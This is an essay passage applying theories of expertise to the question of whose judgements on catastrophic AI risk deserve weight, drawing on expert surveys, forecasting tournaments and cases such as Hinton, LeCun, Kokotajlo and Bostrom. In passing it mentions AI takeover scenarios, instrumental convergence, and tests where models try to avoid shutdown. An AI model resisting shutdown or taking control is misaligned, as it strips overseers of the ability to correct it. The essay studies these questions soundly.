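The table applies each view to one person of each kind. The retired scholar left research a week ago because an accident destroyed her ability to do it, though she still answers settled questions as well as before. The practitioner is the pathologist, the expert in a finished field is the Connect Four player, and the accidental discoverer is the patient with hives. "Yes" means the view counts the person as an expert.

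| View | Retired scholar | Practitioner | Expert in a finished field | Accidental discoverer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce: capacity to advance the field | No | No | No | No |
| Grundmann: evidence and reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fileva: independent judgement | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Quast: service to clients | Yes, while she is willing to help | Yes | Only if someone wants her help | No |
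| Uygun Tunç: reliable informant | Yes, if she is open about her limits | Yes, if she can assess her methods | Yes | No |
| Collins: membership of a community | Yes | Yes | Only if she learned from a group | No |
| Scholz: symptoms | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably not |
| First repair: capacity is sufficient only | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
| Second repair: research experts only | Not a research expert | Not a research expert | Not a research expert | Not a research expert |

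Grundmann defines expertise relative to a time, so the scholar stops being an expert when her knowledge is too outdated for her to be sufficiently competent. Under Uygun Tunç's requirement of honesty, a scholar who says that she has read nothing since her accident can remain a good informant about what her field knew before it, while one who hides this cannot. On Quast's account, the scholar might lose her expertise much sooner, by refusing to answer questions.

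On Uygun Tunç's account, experts differ from well-informed enthusiasts in being able to evaluate the reliability of their own methods. A pathologist who reads slides superbly but doesn't know when a stain might mislead her could therefore fail to qualify as an expert. Few such pathologists can exist, though, since recognising a misleading slide is part of reading slides well.

Quast would count the Connect Four player as an expert only if she taught or advised others, because she, like a chess grandmaster, provides no service merely by playing well. Collins's verdict would depend on how she learned. If she worked through the published solution alone, no community socialised her. Neither how she learned nor whether she teaches or advises others seems relevant to whether she is an expert on the game, which is a point in favour of Grundmann and Fileva.

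The patient with hives is the easiest case, but replacing the patient with Hardy makes it harder. Once Punnett had explained the problem, Hardy had more evidence about inheritance than most people in 1908, and he certainly reasoned from it better. Grundmann can deny that Hardy was an expert in genetics only by appealing to the requirement of sufficient competence, which is left unspecified. Fileva can point out that Hardy did not understand the subject deeply. Quast has perhaps the neatest answer, because he assigns expertise to ranges of tasks instead of whole disciplines. On his account, Hardy was an expert at solving algebraic problems that biologists found difficult, because he could do so reliably, but he could do little else that biologists needed.

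## What each reading implies for judging who speaks on AI risk

Hardy could help biologists with one kind of question but not with most others. Many people who speak about catastrophic risk from AI, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, are in a similar position. Some invented the technology, some test it, some forecast its progress, and some have only argued about it. Researchers who survey expert opinion on this risk have mostly chosen whom to ask by what those people have published.

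### Surveys that select experts by record

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists in Britain and the US. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe this poll alongside their own survey from 2012 and 2013. One of their four groups was the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft Academic Search. Another was the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which accepts only published researchers. The other two groups had attended conferences, one on the philosophy and theory of AI and the other on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Müller and Bostrom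 asked everyone to suppose that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and to divide 100 per cent among five possible outcomes for humanity. The worst was "extremely bad", which they explained as an existential catastrophe.

| Group | Replies | Mean probability of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 100 most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 8% |
| Greek association | 26 of about 250 | 6% |
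| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 24% |

The published researchers were much less worried than the conference-goers. People who attend an AGI conference probably already think AGI is coming and matters, which may explain their answers. This doesn't explain the philosophy group's answers, since its members were often critical of claims that AI would progress easily. Müller and Bostrom had also organised or hosted the conferences, so the conference-goers knew who was asking. The average for all respondents was 18 per cent, but it depends heavily on the AGI group, which supplied 72 of the 170 replies.

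If expertise is a record of contributions, the most-cited authors are the people to ask about AI risk. But Müller and Bostrom counted citations from all years, and their most-cited group was older than the average academic. Citations of work from the 1980s are weak evidence that someone could advance AI in 2013, when neural networks had just begun to overtake older methods.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, sets a lower bar and surveys far more people. It ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its methods *FAQ*. For the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published at any of six leading AI venues in the previous year (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They reached 18,459 working email addresses, offered a reward of $50, and kept the invitation vague so that people's views about risk would not affect whether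 they replied. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 per cent.

The median respondent gave a 5 per cent probability to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, and the mean was 9 per cent. Grace and colleagues also asked three more specific questions about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, each to a different random group. The median was 5 per cent for any such disaster caused by AI, and 10 per cent for one caused by people's inability to control AI. The second is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more probable. Respondents also thought there was an even chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, but not that machines could do every occupation until 2116, although occupations seem to consist of tasks.

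These answers suggest that many respondents had no settled probabilities in mind. Grace and colleagues say their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, but still think that familiarity with the technology puts researchers in a good position to make educated guesses.

The selection rule requires one recent paper. It includes a student who is the seventh author of an image compression paper, but excludes a company researcher whose employer does not let her publish, retired pioneers, and specialists in how governments respond to dangerous technologies. On the ability reading, a recent paper is some evidence that a person can advance a part of machine learning, but few of those parts have much to do with human extinction.

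### What researchers know about the arguments

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked researchers how well they knew the ideas behind concern about existential risk from AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 who replied included about ten AI safety researchers, most of them from a Cambridge fellowship that Field also belonged to.

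One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the claim that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Of Field's respondents, 63 per cent had at most heard of it. The figure in the abstract, that just 21 per cent had heard of it, cannot be right if the other 37 per cent knew at least a little about it. The least concerned respondents tended to know least about such ideas. About 77 per cent of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate them.

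Field suggests that unfamiliarity with safety research influences how people assess the risk. The influence could also run the other way, since people who find the first argument they hear unconvincing have little reason to read more. The survey asked about terms from the safety literature, so it partly measured whether respondents belonged to the safety community. A similar survey about phrenology would probably have found that critics knew fewer of its terms than followers did.

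The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning. A sceptic could conclude that worry comes from not understanding the technology, which is about as justified as concluding that lack of worry comes from not knowing the arguments. On Grundmann's evidence-based definition, someone's view of an argument deserves less weight if they dismiss it without knowing what it is or accept it without knowing how current systems work.

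Newer panels include more kinds of people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) presents forecasts from a group that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. The group includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*). The institute published a fifth round of results in February 2026.

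In the 2025 report, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18 per cent of US working hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time. Most forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence. But the experts disagreed a great deal. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from this disagreement, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty. A panel like this covers economics and policy much better than a survey of authors does, but it leaves out people who will not put numbers on their views or do not have time to keep forecasting.

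*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only 35 per cent had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38 per cent had preferred faster progress. The two surveys used different questions, so opinion may have changed less than these figures suggest. A preference about speed is also weak evidence of how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is, since one person may want to stop because of a 1 per cent risk while another accepts a 10 per cent risk for the sake of new medicines.

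### Does research standing go with accurate forecasts?

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that this raised the question of what people meant by "expert". Tetlock later scored specialists on their predictions, and many did badly.

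The most direct comparison on AI risk comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 169 specialists and superforecasters from June to October 2022. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist gave a 20 per cent probability to a global catastrophe by 2100 and 6 per cent to human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent. The two groups differed most on AI. According to the Longterm Wiki, the median probability of extinction caused by AI was 3 per cent among experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. The organisers paid participants for persuading others, but few changed their minds.

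Selection may explain part of this gap. About 42 per cent of the specialists, but 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which AI risk is a prominent concern. A commenter on the announcement also pointed out that 51 per cent of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. The specialists who took part may have been unusually open to unconventional ideas.

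When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate overall, but the specialists did better on AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Specialists had given this a probability of 8.6 per cent and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across this and three other measures of AI progress, specialists gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent and superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

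These four results are weaker evidence of specialists' insight than they seem, because they all reflect the same rapid improvement in AI models and so are far from independent. The specialists also did worse than the superforecasters on two questions about green technology. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual figure was $7.50. They also overestimated the capture of carbon dioxide from the air by more than the superforecasters did. Perhaps specialists in many fields expect their technology to advance quickly, and the AI specialists happened to work on one that did.

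Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of later progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation of the result could take several years. Todd expected faster progress than most, but he gave only a 7 per cent chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027.

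Todd discusses his own mistakes openly, but he also chose which forecasts to compare, and anyone who tends to expect fast progress will look more accurate after 18 months of it. In other comparisons, forecasters do better or company leaders do worse. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast of the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7 per cent. The median forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 percentage points too low. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five prominent predictions, only one of them as correct. The failures include predictions by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic about what AI would do in 2025.

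A prediction that comes true a year late counts as a failure on such a list, but it can still help someone planning for the next decade. Todd suggests that readers should have assumed that whatever company leaders expected in six months would take between six and 18 months. If he is right, the most accurate group was also the one that could see unreleased models, as we would expect from Grundmann's emphasis on evidence. But company leaders also benefit when investors expect rapid progress, so they might have made the same forecasts without any better evidence.

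### From short-term forecasts to catastrophe

For every risk it examined, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between the accuracy of tournament participants' short-term forecasts and their estimates of long-term risk. It concludes that short-term accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose long-term estimates to believe.

It is easy to see why when the risk is broken into parts. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that AI will surpass people at nearly everything by 2040. She thinks that if it does, there is a 20 per cent chance that its makers will be unable to control it, and that if they cannot, there is a 25 per cent chance that nobody will stop it before it causes a catastrophe. Her estimate of the risk is

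0.4 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 2%.

If recent progress persuades her to raise the first probability to 80 per cent, her estimate doubles to 4 per cent. Someone who agrees with her except about control, and puts that probability at 2 per cent instead of 20, will now have an estimate of 0.4 per cent. Most scored forecasts concern how quickly AI improves. Hinton, LeCun and other prominent researchers disagree at least as much about control, and a good record of forecasting results on mathematics benchmarks is only weak evidence of good judgement about that.

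Even waiting until 2100 would not show who was right. Nobody would be left to score the forecasts if humanity did not survive. The median superforecaster gave survival a probability of 99 per cent and the median specialist 94 per cent, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 0.99 / 0.94, or about 1.05.

People are also bad at expressing very small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were almost a million times lower when the question included examples of unlikely events with their odds. Specialists and superforecasters may be much less suggestible, but they can't learn from repeated scoring on this question as weather forecasters do on theirs.

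Skill at ordinary forecasting may soon matter less when choosing between speakers. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions. He thinks researchers need to learn how this success declines on other kinds of questions, including conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock-market crash. Questions about catastrophe are often conditional because they concern what would happen if AI reached some level of ability.

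### Expertise on part of the question

Ability in one field may not carry over to another. *Misplaced trust in expertise* uses Nathan Ballantyne's term "epistemic trespassers" for experts who pass judgement in fields where they lack competence. Its example is an engineer with a doctorate from MIT who recommended vitamin C as a cure for Covid-19. However, Ballantyne accepts that some questions require evidence and techniques from several fields. AI risk is one of them, so almost anyone who offers a single probability must go beyond their own expertise. They can do this responsibly by saying which parts of their estimate rest on their own knowledge and which on other people's.

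A listener therefore needs to know which part of the question a speaker is competent to answer. Grundmann's definition does not help much if the listener compares speakers with the general public, since nearly everyone prominent in the debate has more evidence about AI than most people. His conditions are more helpful for judging which of the speakers has better evidence on a particular point and which reasons from it more reliably.

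### A retired pioneer: Geoffrey Hinton

Geoffrey Hinton helped develop the methods by which neural networks learn, and in 2024 he won a Nobel Prize in Physics for this work. He left Google in 2023 and has since warned that AI could endanger human civilisation.

Under the record reading, Hinton deserves as much weight as anyone in the field, and nothing he says now can reduce it. But in 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, a prediction that the AI Forecast Ledger scores as missed. That mistake should lower the weight given to his views on how fast institutions will adopt AI. It is less relevant to his views on what neural networks can learn, and hardly relevant to his views on whether people could control a system more intelligent than themselves.

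On the ability reading, Hinton's expertise depends on whether he could still contribute to neural network research, and retirement alone does not show that he could not. His views would deserve more weight if he could identify the weak points in a new result and explain how developers train current models, and less if his examples came mostly from systems he worked on years ago.

Grundmann's test requires looking closely at Hinton's reasons. He often argues that digital systems have an advantage over brains because thousands of copies of a network can learn different things and share them all. Few people are better qualified to judge this. He also argues that less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones. This is a generalisation about people and animals, and his work on neural networks gives him no special authority to make it. A biologist or a political scientist might know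 of better examples or important exceptions. Hinton's warning should therefore carry a lot of weight on how capable AI may become, but on control it should carry only as much as his arguments support.

### An active researcher who doubts the risk: Yann LeCun

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Bengio shares Hinton's worry, but LeCun thinks the probability of AI causing an existential catastrophe is effectively zero, as Field reported in 2025. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company developing a different kind of AI from today's language models.

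The record reading cannot settle this disagreement, because all three men won the same prize for closely related work, and a two-to-one majority among them is hardly better than a coin toss. The ability reading may favour LeCun slightly over Hinton because he is still running a research programme. But his ability to develop new methods does not show that he is right about how they could go wrong.

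LeCun has argued that language models lack an understanding of the physical world and will not reach human-level intelligence. He has also argued that engineers can build objectives and limits into future systems to keep them under control. The first argument is about capability, and new evidence on it arrives every month. His opinion on capability deserves less weight if language models do what he said they could not, and more if they keep failing as he predicted. General surprise at the speed of progress should not count against him unless he predicted slower progress.

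The second argument is harder to test. It would be stronger if his company built capable systems with such limits and outsiders tried hard but failed to make the systems break those limits, and weaker if the limits worked in small systems but not in larger ones. A listener should hold Hinton and Bengio to the same standard, giving them more weight if control methods repeatedly fail for the reasons they give, and less if those methods keep working as models improve.

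Field's finding that unconcerned researchers know less about safety arguments describes a group, so it does not justify discounting LeCun. He publicly debated instrumental convergence with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in 2019, so he knows the argument and rejects it. He has a financial interest in the view that current methods are a dead end, but many people who warn about AI also work for companies that sell it. Such interests are a reason to check a speaker's claims more carefully, but they do not show that the claims are false.

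### A company evaluator with no publications

Suppose an AI company employs someone to test its models for dangerous abilities before release. She has published nothing, so the AI Impacts survey would not include her. Under the record reading, she has no standing outside the company.

It seems wrong to deny that the researcher is an expert, for the same reason that it would have been wrong to deny that GCHQ's cryptographers were. She may be able to advance research on AI safety even if a confidentiality agreement prevents her from showing it. Grundmann's definition favours her most of all, because she has seen how unreleased models behave, and Hinton and LeCun may not have.

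Outsiders cannot check her evidence, but they have better reason to trust her if independent testers with access to the same model reach the same results, or if she predicted in writing how it would behave before they tested it. Her claims also deserve more weight if she describes the tests precisely enough for others to repeat them on public models. They deserve less if her employer chooses which results she may mention, whether she says a model is dangerous or safe. The company may want to reassure regulators, but it may also want customers to think its model is extraordinarily powerful.

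Her evidence has limits even if outsiders can confirm it. A test may show that a model can help someone make a weapon, or that it tries to avoid being shut down in a simulation, but not how governments will respond or whether the model would behave the same way outside the laboratory. If she uses her test results to estimate a 30 per cent chance of extinction, her access to unreleased models supports only the results.

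More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the frontier", a statement calling for an international effort to develop tools for managing the speed of AI development (listed among the sources of 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*). Many of the signatories share employers, colleagues and information, so their judgments are not independent. Their signatures are good evidence that concern is common inside these companies, but weaker evidence that the concern is justified. The same caution would apply to a statement by 1,350 employees that the risk was negligible.

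In September 2026, Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that leading figures in the field had backed a warning from an Anthropic researcher. Such outside support adds to the evidence if they examined the reasons for the warning themselves, but if they relied on the researcher's word, it mostly shows that they trust the researcher.

### A forecaster with a scored record

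In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, which predicted how AI would develop over the next five years. He later founded the AI Futures Project and led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI agents become able to take control from humanity. He has graded his 2021 predictions in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

His technical predictions did well, according to Nardo (2026) in *Forecasting alpha is running out*. He expected chatbots that would reason by writing notes to themselves, followed by agents, and he was roughly right about the computing power used in the largest training run of 2024. Most of his political and cultural predictions failed. He expected a surge in AI propaganda and an internet divided along ideological lines, and he says he was probably wrong that AI would shift people's political views. Nardo sees the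 same pattern in *AI 2027*, which was roughly right about technology but wrongly predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026. Todd estimates that events have moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed.

Superforecasters have almost the opposite record to Kokotajlo's. They earned their reputation largely by forecasting geopolitics, and they were worse than AI specialists at predicting AI progress. On the evidence so far, Kokotajlo deserves more weight on what AI will be able to do in three years, and superforecasters probably deserve more on whether the US and China will reach an agreement about AI. Neither record is much evidence about whether people could control a system more capable than themselves.

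Kokotajlo could have made all his predictions without contributing to machine learning, just as someone can predict election winners without contributing to political science. Croce could count him as an expert only if AI forecasting is its own domain, with disputed questions that Kokotajlo can answer. Treating it as one seems reasonable, since people now argue about how to forecast AI and learn from their mistakes. Grundmann's definition fits forecasters more easily, because they are good at reasoning carefully from evidence.

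A forecaster's views should count for more if their predictions were precise, were scored by other people and covered many separate developments. Self-grading is weaker evidence, even when it is as candid as Kokotajlo's, because forecasters can interpret their own vague predictions generously and count them as correct. A long list of correct predictions is also weaker evidence than its length suggests if they all follow from the assumption that AI will keep improving quickly. The same is true of a sceptic who correctly predicts every year that AI will not yet have transformed the economy. Todd notes that most forecasters, including him, were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far, but a forecaster could get this right each year from a single assumption about how slowly economies change.

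### A theorist with no record in machine learning

Some of the best-known arguments about AI come from people who have never trained a model. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named instrumental convergence and set out the case for worrying about AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Another philosopher, Hubert Dreyfus, argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that AI researchers were badly overestimating what their programs could achieve.

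If only contributions to machine learning count, neither man is an expert on AI. But the question of whether machines with different goals would seek the same means involves reasoning about goals and choices, which philosophers and economists study, as well as machine learning. Like Hardy in genetics, a theorist may therefore help answer it without being able to improve any algorithm. Such a theorist still needs good information about how AI systems work, and has to get most of it from other people, as Hardy got his biology from Punnett.

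Requiring publications in machine learning before listening to the theorist's argument would be unfair, since anyone can examine an argument whose premises are public. The theorist's unsupported assertions deserve much less weight. If Bostrom gave a probability of catastrophe without explaining it, a listener would have little reason to prefer it to one from a careful reader of his book.

A theorist gains credibility by predicting something before anyone has observed it. If instrumental convergence implies that AI systems will resist being switched off, it is significant if researchers later find this resistance in systems that nobody trained or instructed to resist, but less so if they find it only after trying hundreds of artificial situations. Nardo credits some people with using conceptual reasoning alone to predict misalignment, which is AI behaviour that conflicts with what its developers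 intended. To judge these successes, we would also need to know how many of their other predictions failed.

A theorist's opinion should carry less weight if no possible observation would count against the theory. Someone who treats disobedient models as proof of danger and obedient models as proof of deception has stopped learning from evidence. So has someone who responds, whenever a machine does something that was supposed to be impossible, by saying that the task never required intelligence.

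Theorists also need to show that their arguments apply to the systems people have built. Dreyfus mainly criticised programs that followed explicit rules. Many AI researchers later accepted much of his criticism, but it does not show that neural networks, which learn from examples, have the same limits. Many early arguments for worrying about AI were about a machine that pursues only one goal, written down by its designers. Developers do not write a goal into a language model this way, so anyone who uses those arguments today has to explain why its training would produce dangerous goals. A theorist who can do this in enough detail for machine-learning researchers to test the argument deserves a hearing from them, whether or not the theorist has published at one of their conferences.
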